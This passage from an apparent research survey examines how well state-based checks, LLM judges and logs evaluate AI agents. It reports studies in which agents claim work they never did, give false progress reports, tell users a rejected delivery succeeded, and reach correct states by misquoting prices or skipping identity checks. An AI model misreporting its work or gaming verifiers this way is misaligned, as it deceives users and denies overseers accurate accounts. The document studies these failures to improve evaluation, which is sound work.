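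The unreliability of agents' reports would matter much less if an LLM judge could spot false successes by reading the conversation. Advani tested five judges on τ²-bench runs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Advani measured each judge's AUROC, which here is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

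The best result was 0.64, from Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's final message. With the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, it scored 0.63. The judges also rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes, evidently because the agents' confident language misled them. AUROC for this comparison was between 0.18 and 0.30, whereas a judge that recognized every failure would have scored about 0.5, since both groups had failed.

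The paper reports that judges failed on AppWorld as well, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but this result is much weaker evidence. The test set contained 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, and the judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. The correct answer was "no" in all 200 cases, so a perfect judge would also have scored about 0.5. The judges also saw only the sequence of calls, without the results.

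Advani also trained simple classifiers that count words and pairs of words. On τ²-bench tasks outside the training data, one such classifier separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The AppWorld detector reached 0.95 using the sequence of calls, but it separated false successes from honest failures. Both groups are failed runs, and by definition they differ only in what the agent wrote in the status field, which a monitor could read directly.

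For companies that review only a small share of conversations, the paper compares how many false successes each method finds when it flags the most suspicious 10% of runs. The detector found 72%, and half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. The best judge found 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the reported precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs used to test the detector and about 45% of those used to test the judge. Flagging 10% of the judge's runs could therefore find at most about 22% of their false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on these proportions, and it was 0.83 for the detector and 0.64 for the judge.

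The detector learns vocabulary, and its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. When GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures in a confident style, the detector's classification changed for 10 of them. Advani therefore recommends using it to choose which runs to review, and suggests checking the environment directly when the stakes are high.

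The evidence for premise 1 is strongest where the transcript lacks the fact needed to check the agent's claim. No judge could learn from the timed-out call alone that the first refund had gone through. Where the tool results contain the answer, success depends on the judge. None of the five judges Advani tested dates from 2026, so newer models may do better, particularly if they can inspect the environment.

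### Claims about work that changes nothing

An evaluator cannot detect some false claims from a state record. If a user asks an agent to review 240 files and it reads one, a diff of the folder would contain only the agent's report, just as it would if the agent had read them all. To find out what the agent read, an evaluator needs a record of its actions, which in most tests is the transcript.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, define an overclaim as a final response that reports work the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a check of a software release, a review of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next round of work. Each task involves 100 to 519 files, few enough to fit into the context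 window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of every proprietary model tested.

A program counted a file as touched if the tool results contained at least one line that occurs in no other file. This standard is generous, since reading one line of a long file could be enough. For runs that missed at least one file, an LLM judge received the agent's report and the list of untouched files, so it did not have to work out from the transcript what the agent had done. The judge assigned one of three verdicts: admission if the report disclosed the gap, omission if it did not mention the gap, and overclaim if it explicitly claimed a complete review.

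Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Grok-4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, meaning they overstated what the agent had covered or didn't mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them "in full".

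The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each task to see whether the gaps mattered:

| Verdict | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Admission | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Omission | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The rate of missed defects was about 1.8 times as high in runs where the agent overclaimed as in runs where it touched every file. The rate was higher still in runs where the agent admitted that it had not touched every file, so overclaiming itself does not cause the misses. Detection depended on whether the agent saw the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. Overclaiming still gives the user a reason not to check the remaining files, when an admission would have let them know that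 someone needs to.

When agents had to delegate part of the reading to other agents, they completed more reviews, but their reports on the incomplete ones were misleading more often. Smyth and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, in which they either required or prohibited delegation. Requiring it raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Because fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reports still fell from about 46% to about 30% of all runs.

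These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks mostly by trying them out on Claude Opus, and they note that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They also ran the judge eight times on each incomplete run, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. The verdicts are therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

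### Reports made during a run

Agents also report on their progress before they finish, and some software uses these reports to decide whether to let the agent continue. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a telecom run in which the customer's connection had to reach 200 megabits per second. The connection measured only 27.5, but the agent declared the task done and the software stopped the agent.

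Wang and colleagues asked agents on τ²-bench to end each message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. A program found the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the resulting state. Each tag therefore refers to a known point in the conversation. The state is the same whether the agent is gathering information or ready to act, so either tag was acceptable before the first change.

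In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose a correct tag for 90.6% to 99.4% of messages before they had changed anything and for 87.3% to 88.9% after the task was complete. Between their first change and completion, they chose correctly for only 5.8% to 11.5% of messages. Across the five models that did worst in this middle period, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags understated progress by naming a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest claimed completion too early.

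Newer models made a different error. GPT-6 Astra was correct every time in the middle of a task but only 48.1% of the time after completion, when it tended to report that work remained. The meaning of the tag may explain part of this, because some telecom tasks correctly end with a transfer to a human, and an agent may hesitate to call a problem completed when it has only passed it on. Extraction can also distort results. GPT-6 Astra put its tags inside a data structure that the strict parser did not accept, and it scored zero until the researchers removed the wrapper.

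An agent can reach the correct final state and still make false reports along the way. One GPT-5.5 run succeeded even though both of its mid-task reports were wrong. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from agent training, where the consequences go beyond one misleading message. The task was to deliver audio clips by an approved route and report on the delivery accurately. In two recorded runs, the agent tried to deliver the clips to a download tray before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. One agent apologized for the error, while the other told the user that it had "prepared and delivered the bundle".

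Both agents later obtained permission and delivered the clips correctly, and both received full reward. The verifier, written by an AI agent, checked the choice of clips, the delivery receipt and the absence of unrelated deliveries, but it did not check the messages. By the end of the run there was a delivery, so even comparing the false message with the final state would have found nothing wrong. An evaluator would have to compare the message with the state when the agent sent it. This single case doesn't show how often training rewards false reports, but it does show that a verifier can assess the final state correctly while giving the agent no reason to be truthful. Corrupt success, in which an agent reaches the right state by breaking rules or inventing facts, passes such verifiers for the same reason.

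### False statements and intent to deceive

A mismatch between a claim and a record shows that the claim is false, but not why the agent made it. Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for mistaken beliefs about the world, as distinct from cases where a model may know it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. But their formal test checks only whether a claim is false, so it cannot separate the two. The agent that reported one refund after a timeout was mistaken in good faith, and a lying agent could have sent the same message.

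Overclaims seem harder to excuse, because the evidence against them is in the agent's own context. Smyth and colleagues still define them without reference to intent, and none of their prompts gave the agent a reason to lie. They suggest that training may reward convincing reports as much as finished work, or that agents may have learned to claim completion on tasks so easy that the claim was always true. They tested neither explanation. They note that OpenAI blamed similar false claims by its earlier o3 model on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, and that it then trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

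To establish deception, a researcher would also need evidence of what the agent believed. Some honesty tests try to get this evidence by asking a model what it thinks, then pressuring it to say something else. Without such evidence, an ordinary lapse can look like a lie. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty proof, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently because it knew the standard argument, and then approved the proof. In those runs it also claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The transcript could not disprove this claim, because every line of the file had entered the model's context.

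## What the final state does not show about how it was reached

According to premise 2, the final state carries what matters about how the agent did the task. One way to test this is to look for pairs of runs that leave identical databases, although anyone running the shop would want to tell them apart:

| First run | Second run | Database afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that the order is too old for a refund | Sends no reply | unchanged |
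| Verifies the customer's identity, then refunds 80 dollars | Refunds 80 dollars without verifying | one refund of 80 dollars |
| Searches for an earlier refund, finds none, then pays | Pays without searching | one refund of 80 dollars |

Looking something up, asking a question and explaining a rule usually don't change the tables, so an agent can skip any of them without affecting the state diff. In the last two rows, the second agent gets the right result by luck, because it would also pay an impostor or a customer who had already received the money.

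### Refusing and doing nothing

Some airline tasks in τ-bench require the agent to refuse a request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

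Zhu and colleagues say a benchmark must meet two conditions. The first, outcome validity, is that a positive result means the agent completed the task. The second, task validity, is that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The empty agent violates task validity because it passes without knowing any ticketing rules. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers both conditions. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity. For state comparisons, the checklist requires a target state complex enough that trivial changes cannot produce it. A refusal task cannot meet this requirement with a state check alone, because its target is the starting state.

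Later versions do not seem to have fixed the problem completely. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined τ-bench runs by newer models. In one run, a customer wanted to cancel a basic-economy ticket because of a family emergency. The rules did not allow it, and the task included written assertions that the agent should not cancel or change the reservation. Mistral-Large-3 offered to cancel anyway and promised a 100-dollar travel certificate. The customer accepted, but the conversation ended before the agent could call the cancellation tool, so the reservation was unchanged and the run passed. Cao and colleagues did not rerun the empty agent, but it would have left the same database.

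A benchmark for robot agents in *Ludi0.1* (2026) avoids this by testing the conversation as well. In its 28 simulated scenarios, the simulator must reach the required end state and the agent must pass "interaction gates", such as reporting honestly that it cannot reach an object. A program checks the gates. If the only failure concerns the agent's wording, an LLM judge may overturn it, but the judge cannot overturn failures in tool use or the final state. A shop could likewise require both unchanged tables and a message that declines the refund, so an idle agent would fail.

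### Corrupt success

To count corrupt successes, Cao and colleagues developed Procedure-Aware Evaluation (PAE), which has four axes:

- utility: whether the agent completed the task by the benchmark's own criterion;
- efficiency: how many turns, tool calls and tokens (units of text) it used, and how long it took;
- interaction quality: among other things, whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered every question;
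- procedural integrity: whether its actions complied with the policy, and whether its statements about the policy, the data and its own actions were accurate.

Integrity has four components, each scored 0 or 1: policy compliance (pc), policy faithfulness (pf), execution consistency (ec) and data faithfulness (df). Cao and colleagues multiply these and two interaction scores, for the customer's intent and questions (qf), by the benchmark's result *U*:

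*U*′ = *U* × *I*<sub>pc</sub> × *I*<sub>pf</sub> × *I*<sub>ec</sub> × *I*<sub>df</sub> × *I*<sub>intent</sub> × *I*<sub>qf</sub>

One lapse anywhere in the conversation therefore turns a success into a failure. Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each airline and retail task, with GPT-5 as the judge of the six scores. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt:

| Domain | Model | Reported success | Success after gating | Corrupt share of successes |
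|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

In retail, applying the gate reverses the ranking of Kimi and Mistral, so a company that chose between them by reported success would pick the one that broke more rules.

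Some of these violations would harm customers. Kimi moved one passenger to the correct flight but told the passenger it left at 5 p.m., when the tool result listed 11 p.m. Mistral quoted another passenger $69 for an upgrade, got the passenger's agreement and then charged $209. Both final databases matched the answer key, which covered the new bookings but not what the customers had heard or agreed to.

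Other violations are slight. In one, Kimi said that passengers cannot modify basic-economy tickets but left out an exception for cabin upgrades. This fails the gate just as a fabricated departure time would, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. Most of the violations also concern what the agents said. In the airline domain, false or unsupported statements about policy or data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's, while policy-compliance violations made up 24% to 35%. The headline range is therefore better evidence that agents misinformed customers than that they took unauthorized actions.

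Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model, so the judge's errors do not explain the airline figures. They report no similar review of the runs the judge had cleared, so the true rate could be higher.

### Which broken rules matter

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) report an even higher rate in *Willful Disobedience*. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, then uses LLM judges to check each run against them. They applied it to τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule.

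One formatting rule may account for most of that figure. The agent's instructions forbid it to write to the customer in the same message as a tool call, and breaches of this rule make up 449 of the 723 violations. The paper mentions 128 of the 140 Claude runs in connection with this rule, but it is unclear whether all 128 broke it or just broke some rule. If all 128 broke it, only 12 runs did not, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect-score runs must have. Nearly all of the 48 would then have counted as violations even if the agent had done nothing else wrong. The paper does not break the 48 down by rule, so it doesn't establish how many contain a lapse that a customer would notice.

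Breaking the formatting rule is usually harmless. In the paper's main example, the agent said it would proceed with two cancellations in the same message in which it made them. The statement was true and did the customer no harm. Breaking the rule could matter if the agent announced a refund before the refund tool had returned a result. AgentPex also marked this agent down for not looking up the reservations again afterwards, but that step came from a plan AgentPex generated for the task.

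The more serious violations were rarer. In seven instances, o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity, an error neither of the other models made. A shop that chose its agent by average score on workflow rules would still pick o4-mini, which scored 80.6 out of 100, compared with 63.7 for GPT-4.1 and 59.2 for Claude.

### Event logs and permitted paths

An evaluator can check a single rule by querying an event log. For example, the query can test whether each refund came after a successful identity check for the same customer in the same conversation. This doesn't require a judge, and the agent can do everything else in any order. The result can be wrong if someone forged a log entry or failed to record one.

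An LLM judge often cannot tell from the final action alone whether it was authorized. *Same Action, Different Justification* uses pairs of runs that end in the same action, where only one run was properly authorized. Three LLM judges that saw only the tool's name, target and parameters could tell the runs apart when those details revealed the intent. They almost always failed when the answer depended on the scope of a delegated permission or on a verifiable chain of approvals. In the approval-chain cases, they mostly allowed actions that they should have blocked.

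Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, encode all the permitted paths for a task. They use a deterministic finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which action leads from one state to the next:

DFA = (*Q*, 𝒜, α, *q*₀, *F*)

*Q* is the set of states, 𝒜 the set of possible tool calls with their arguments, α the transition function, *q*₀ the initial state and *F* the set of final states. If α has no transition for a call in the current state, the call counts as harmful and the automaton stays in that state. In the shop, a refund would have a transition from the state "identity verified" but none from the initial state. The states have to represent more than the database's contents, because an identity check can change the automaton's state without changing any table.

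CORE removes repeated calls and lookups that do not advance the automaton, and compares the remaining sequence *x* with each reference sequence *y*. Path correctness is the highest value of

PC(*x*, *y*) = 1 − 2 LD(*x*, *y*) / (|*x*| + |*y*| + LD(*x*, *y*))

where LD is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, and |*x*| is the length of *x*. Suppose the reference is "verify, cancel, refund" and the agent only cancels and refunds. The distance is 1, so path correctness is 1 − 2/(2 + 3 + 1), or 0.67. If both actions require verification, both calls are harmful and the harmful-call rate is 100%. The path score rewards the agent for resembling the reference, while the harmful-call rate registers that everything it did was unauthorized. CORE's other three metrics take account of the order of the steps, penalize early harmful calls more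 than late ones, and compare the number of calls with the length of a reference path.

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight models, most of them small, on simulated tasks such as running a farm robot or enforcing a website's terms of service. In the legal-compliance tasks, every final state was correct, but average path correctness was only 0.41. In one task, the agent had to check whether the terms included a rule against fraud and, if so, enforce it. An agent that enforced the rule without checking still ended in the right state.

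The comparison makes outcome checks look somewhat weaker than they are. The leaderboard method that gave the legal-compliance runs 100% for their final states also checks for a minimum sequence of calls, and only 43.6% of the runs passed that check. Path correctness also depends on which references the evaluator allows. When Michelakis and colleagues added repaired versions of the agents' own paths as references, the average for the desktop tasks rose from 0.57 to 0.81, though the agents' actions were the same.

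### Checks on what the agent looked up

An agent that tells a customer "there was no earlier refund" may be right without having checked. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, calls an answer "state-invalid correct" if it is true but the agent reached it by using evidence it should not have used or without making a search it should have made. One of the paper's questions is whether an employee, Morgan, could have known on March 5 that a client might leave. An agent might answer yes based on a report from March 12. The client was at risk, but Morgan could not have read the report on March 5 because it did not exist yet.

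GroundEval has three tracks. "Perspective" covers what a person could have known at a given time, "Counterfactual" covers whether one event caused another, and "Silence" covers whether the agent searched the relevant places before claiming that something did not exist. For each question, a contract specifies the required checks and the permitted evidence without prescribing a sequence of steps. A program then scores the answer and the recorded searches:

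*S*<sub>adj</sub> = (*w*<sub>a</sub> *S*<sub>answer</sub> + *w*<sub>t</sub> *S*<sub>traj</sub>) × (1 − *v*)²

The weights *w*<sub>a</sub> and *w*<sub>t</sub> depend on the track, and *v* is the rate of access and time violations. In Silence, the answer has a weight of 0.3 and the search path 0.7, so an unsupported "no" gets little credit even if it is true.

In one test, an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro said that a page did not exist in a simulated company's files, although it had never opened the page. Its answer score was 0, its path score was 0.273 and its total score was 0.191. Two LLM judges that saw only the question and the answer scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85, and one praised the agent for checking all the activity on that date.

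This is good evidence against judges that see only the text, but not against checking final answers. The answers in this example and the paper's other two worked examples were all wrong, so an ordinary answer key would have caught them. Flynt does not report how often a correct answer rested on an invalid search, and premise 2 depends on that figure. The questions may also be a poor measure of research skill, because in two of the three tracks the agent scored higher without access to the files than with it.

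*EVIDENT* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use websites. It separates whether an agent appears to have completed the task from whether it observed evidence for its claims, since an agent may fill a gap with information from its model's training. Such checks can miss evidence. Flynt notes that a document a developer placed in the agent's prompt in advance does not appear among the agent's searches. A contract drafted from one recorded run also omits any check the agent did not make in that run, unless a human reviewer adds it.

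### The case for reading the logs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators have to examine what agents do and not just their results. It gives three reasons. A score can misrepresent an agent's ability because the agent took a shortcut or the test was faulty. Ability in a test may not carry over to real use. A good score can also conceal dangerous behavior. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly would leave the same outcome as one that never considered it.

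In a case study of 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues read the logs, first with LLM judges and then by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. The estimated share of tasks that an agent completes in all of five attempts averaged 20.8% across the models on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. This implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so hardly any agent could pass those reliably. Once the logs had been used to repair the state check, it could run without them.

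Kirgis and colleagues also looked at 13 of the sound tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were similar. An improper refund changes the database, so a state check would normally fail these runs. But the score does not distinguish between kinds of failure, so an agent gets zero whether it gives away money or fails to find a flight.

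Critics object that log analysis at scale relies on LLM judges and so brings back the unreliability it is meant to remove. Kirgis and colleagues reply that checking a log for one specific behavior is much easier than carrying out the task. The evidence is mixed. Advani's judges did poorly when asked whether a run had succeeded, even with the full task specification, but humans confirmed most of the specific violations that the judge in PAE found.

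### The defense of scoring only outcomes

Kirgis and colleagues also argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in use, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the task. The agent that pays without searching for an earlier refund succeeds only when there isn't one. Their argument responds to the view that "a win is a win". On that view, reaching the goal by an unforeseen route is itself a sign of ability, evaluators should not prescribe an agent's methods, and separate tests can deal with safety.

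The practical defense is harder to dismiss, because a single reference path rules out valid alternatives and, according to *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025), scales poorly. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) tries to allow for alternatives by deriving every permitted order of calls from the dependencies between tools. For a task that turns a list of popular movies into slides, this gives five paths. But the benchmark stops following a path at the first call that does not match it, so an agent that found a sixth would fail. In the shop, a careful agent might verify a customer by sending a code to their phone. If the automaton covered only passwords, CORE would count the agent's next call as harmful.

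Comparing final states lets an agent choose how to reach the expected state, but it can also fail an agent for a good solution that the task's author did not anticipate. In another run that Cao and colleagues examined, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel a basic-economy ticket, move it to another date or add insurance to it. It then offered the customer a new booking for $186, which the policy allowed. The customer agreed, but the simulation ended before the agent could book the flight, and the run passed. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have failed, because the answer key required an unchanged database.

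The objection about valid alternatives applies much more to prescribed sequences than to individual rules. If the shop requires an identity check before every refund, a query that enforces this rule excludes no valid alternative. For such tasks premise 2 is false, and the evaluator needs a log as well as the final state. The evaluator also has to know which instructions are binding. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers separate mandatory constraints from optional guidance when they write an agent's instructions. The shop could then fail every run that skips the identity check, and count messages that combine text with a tool call without failing the run for them.

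## Facts the record leaves out

The shop can query a log for identity checks only if its software writes identity checks to the log. Premise 3 is that the record holds every fact that matters. Where it fails, a verifier can be right about every row and still pass a run that did harm somewhere else. Suppose the agent cancels order 1042 and refunds 80 dollars, and both tables end up exactly as they should. Any of these problems could remain:

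| What the record misses | Example in the shop | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Things outside the schema | The customer keeps loyalty points from the cancelled order | A points table that the evaluator did not include |
| Effects in connected systems | The customer's bank rejects the refund | The payment company's records |
| Effects after the last snapshot | The warehouse ships the order the next morning | A second query a day later |
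| Information disclosed | The agent tells the customer where another customer lives | The transcript |
| What people now believe | The customer expects the money today, but it will take a week | The customer |

### Cases of each kind

In business software, an agent's change to one table often has effects outside it. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of raising a support incident to the highest priority. The software then assigns the incident, starts a timer for the promised response, sends a notification and creates an escalation record. A state record with only an incidents table would show the new priority and assignee, but not the timer or the escalation.

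A record of one system can leave out effects in a connected system. For example, a program can create a Google Calendar event without notifying the guests. Google's *Enum EventsResource.InsertRequest.SendUpdatesEnum*, a reference page for programmers, warns that the event may then not sync to external calendars and that some users may lose it altogether. A check of the organizer's calendar would find the event and pass the run, even if a guest who uses another company's calendar never sees it.

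Some effects of an agent's actions occur after the last snapshot. In ClawsBench, the benchmark that uses copies of Gmail, Slack and other office services, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 20 permanent Gmail filters when asked for a one-time cleanup. If the record has a table for filters, a snapshot can show them, but not the messages they will catch in later weeks.

Only some disclosures of confidential information change the database. In another ClawsBench task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shared non-disclosure agreements and confidential contracts with a single call, which changes the sharing permissions in the database. The agent in *One Success Isn't Reliability* could reveal a hotel's confidential classification in conversation without changing the database.

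A user may still hold a false belief after the error that caused it has been corrected. When Slack returned an error because a channel did not exist, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 sent their messages to Slackbot, Slack's automated assistant, and reported that the intended recipient had received them. A verifier can refute this report by checking the messages table, which lists where each message went. But the table does not record that the user believes a colleague has been informed, and resending the message to the right person would not undo anything the user had done in the meantime.

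Adding tables would solve the problem of the escalation record, but the tables still would not show what a customer believes. They would record a disclosure made in conversation only if the evaluator also kept the messages.

### Workflows that the agent cannot see

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, January 2026) is a benchmark that measures how agents cope when software changes rows on its own. It uses a developer's copy of the business platform ServiceNow, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. A business rule makes an immediate change when its conditions are met, such as setting one field according to the values of others. A workflow can carry out several steps across several tables or systems.

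The benchmark has 234 tasks:

- in 50, an agent carries out a job that takes 13 actions on average, subject to constraints such as "Flagged articles should not be published";
- in 50, a model reads a recorded run and has to name the constraint that was violated and the action responsible;
- in 67, a model predicts which database changes a series of actions will cause;
- in 67, a model works out from the database changes which actions caused them.

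Gupta and colleagues compare two kinds of observation. In the standard setting, the agent sees only the tool's response, such as a success message or an error code. In what they call the oracle setting, it also receives an audit list of the changes that followed its action, including those made by hidden workflows. Each entry has the form (table, column, old value, new value).

The main example concerns equipment that requires a security clearance. One constraint forbids transferring an asset to a user whose clearance is lower than the asset requires. Two workflows run in the background. Whenever an assignment changes, the clearance workflow lowers the user's clearance by one if the user has more than three assets. Whenever a clearance changes, the removal workflow takes away any asset that requires a higher clearance than the user now has.

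Suppose user X has clearance 3 and holds assets A, B and C, which require only clearance 1. The agent has to assign assets D and E, which both require clearance 3:

| Event | X's clearance | X's assets | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | A, B, C | |
| The agent assigns D | 3 | A, B, C, D | success |
| The clearance workflow runs | 2 | A, B, C, D | nothing |
| The removal workflow runs | 2 | A, B, C | nothing |
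| The agent assigns E | 2 | A, B, C, E | success |
| Both workflows run again | 1 | A, B, C | nothing |

Either assignment would have been valid at the start. Assigning D lowered X's clearance, so assigning E violated the constraint, and X ended up with neither asset. An agent that saw the audit entry (users, clearance, 3, 2) would have had a reason to stop before assigning E.

An evaluator could miss this as well. A diff of the assets table alone would be empty, as if the agent had done nothing. A diff that also covered the users table would show that X's clearance fell from 3 to 1. Neither diff would show that X briefly held an asset without the required clearance, because that happened between the snapshots.

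The audit entries also do not identify the row that changed. If two users' clearances both fell from 3 to 2, their entries would be identical. Gupta and colleagues report that agents lost track of individual users and incidents even with the full list of changes, and the missing identifiers may be part of the reason.

### What agents gained from audit entries

Gupta and colleagues report two success rates for the 50 jobs. Plain success is how often the agent reaches the goal, and clean success is how often it does so without violating any constraint along the way.

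| Model | Plain success, tool responses only | Plain success, with audit entries | Clean success, tool responses only | Clean success, with audit entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

The paper reports that audit entries increased clean success by up to seven times, but from a very low base. GPT-5.1 went from one clean success in 50 tasks to seven, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by a slightly larger factor, from two to 15. Plain success rose by a factor of 1.8 at most. Even with audit entries, the best agent completed fewer than a third of the tasks cleanly. Some tasks were impossible without violating a constraint, and none of the models recognized this, although their instructions told them to report such cases.

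The difference between plain and clean success is more directly relevant to premise 3 than the gain is. With tool responses only, GPT-5.1 reached the goal in 11 tasks but violated a constraint in 10 of them. An evaluator whose record covered the goals but not the constraints would have counted all 11 as successes.

These rates do not show how often ordinary work triggers a hidden violation. Experts designed the 50 tasks to trigger one, and the tasks are variations on only ten templates. The agents also had to follow the steps in the order given, even when a shortcut would have avoided the violation. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

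Models that only read about a run had the same difficulty. Given the actions and tool responses from a recorded run, four models correctly named both the violated constraint and the action responsible in 4% to 6% of cases. With audit entries, they did so in 24% to 42%, which further supports premise 1. Runs with several violations remained difficult, and their records were also longer, averaging 109,000 tokens compared with 53,000 for runs with one violation.

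### Predicting which tables will change

An agent without audit entries would have to predict the hidden changes. Gupta and colleagues scored these predictions by dividing the number of entries in both the prediction and the log by the number in either. Three models averaged between 18% and 22%.

Nair and colleagues, most of whom work at ServiceNow, examined why these predictions fail. In their benchmark, CascadeBench, a single action sets off three to seven business rules. They tested seven models without access to the rules, and counted a predicted change as correct if it named the right table and field. For the table on which the agent acted, the overlap between predicted and actual changes was 0.56 to 0.60. For changes that rules made in other tables, it was zero for six models and 0.04 for the seventh. When agents based on four leading models could look up the rules in the running system,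 overlap for these other tables rose to 0.62 to 0.65.

This test used only 37 cases, but the difference is large, and it suggests reading the rules before deciding what to include in the record, because they specify which tables an action can affect. However, many companies restrict permission to read them. Some outcomes also depend on timing, for example when an immediate rule and a delayed one both write to the same field. Evaluators can see these outcomes only when the system runs, and the audit log alone does not show the order in which the rules ran.

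### What a platform's audit table contains

Nair and colleagues take their ground truth from ServiceNow's audit table. According to ServiceNow's *Exploring Auditing* (2026), each entry in that table gives the record's identifier, the field, the old and new values, the time, the user who made the change and any reason given. These entries contain more than the four-part entries in World of Workflows, and enough to tell two users' clearances apart.

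The platform tracks incidents, changes and problems by default, and administrators can turn on auditing for other tables. Even then, it leaves out many updates:

- changes made by software upgrades and data imports;
- most system fields, and any field that an administrator has marked as not audited;
- some updates made through custom pages;
- updates by inactivity monitors, which check for neglected records.

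ServiceNow notes that a record's history may show 132 updates when the audit table has only seven, because the table excludes some updates. Most of these exclusions make sense for administrators, since hundreds of entries from an inactivity monitor would bury the useful ones. But they can mislead an evaluator who treats a missing entry as proof that nothing changed. The table also tracks only when records are created, updated or deleted, so an evaluator cannot use it to find out which records an agent read, even though reading is often the first step in a disclosure.

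Before the platform's Brazil release in 2026, some changes could also be missing from the table. The software wrote each entry in a background process after making the change, so cancelling the transaction at the wrong moment could leave the change unrecorded. Since that release, it writes the change and its entry in the same transaction unless an older setting prevents this.

Benchmark designers also remove some of what the system does record. Gupta and colleagues left system tables out of their "oracle" observation because some actions cause hundreds of changes there, most of them irrelevant to the task. Nair and colleagues removed identifiers, timestamps and bookkeeping fields. They also had to add their own log, because the audit table shows what changed but not which rule changed it.

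### When hidden side effects matter

Pysklo and colleagues take a different view of side effects in Agent-Diff, their benchmark on copies of four office services. They consider a service's internal side effects, such as notifications, analytics and caching, "invisible to the agent and irrelevant for evaluation". They describe a service as a function

*f* : (*r*, *S*) → (*S*′, *O*)

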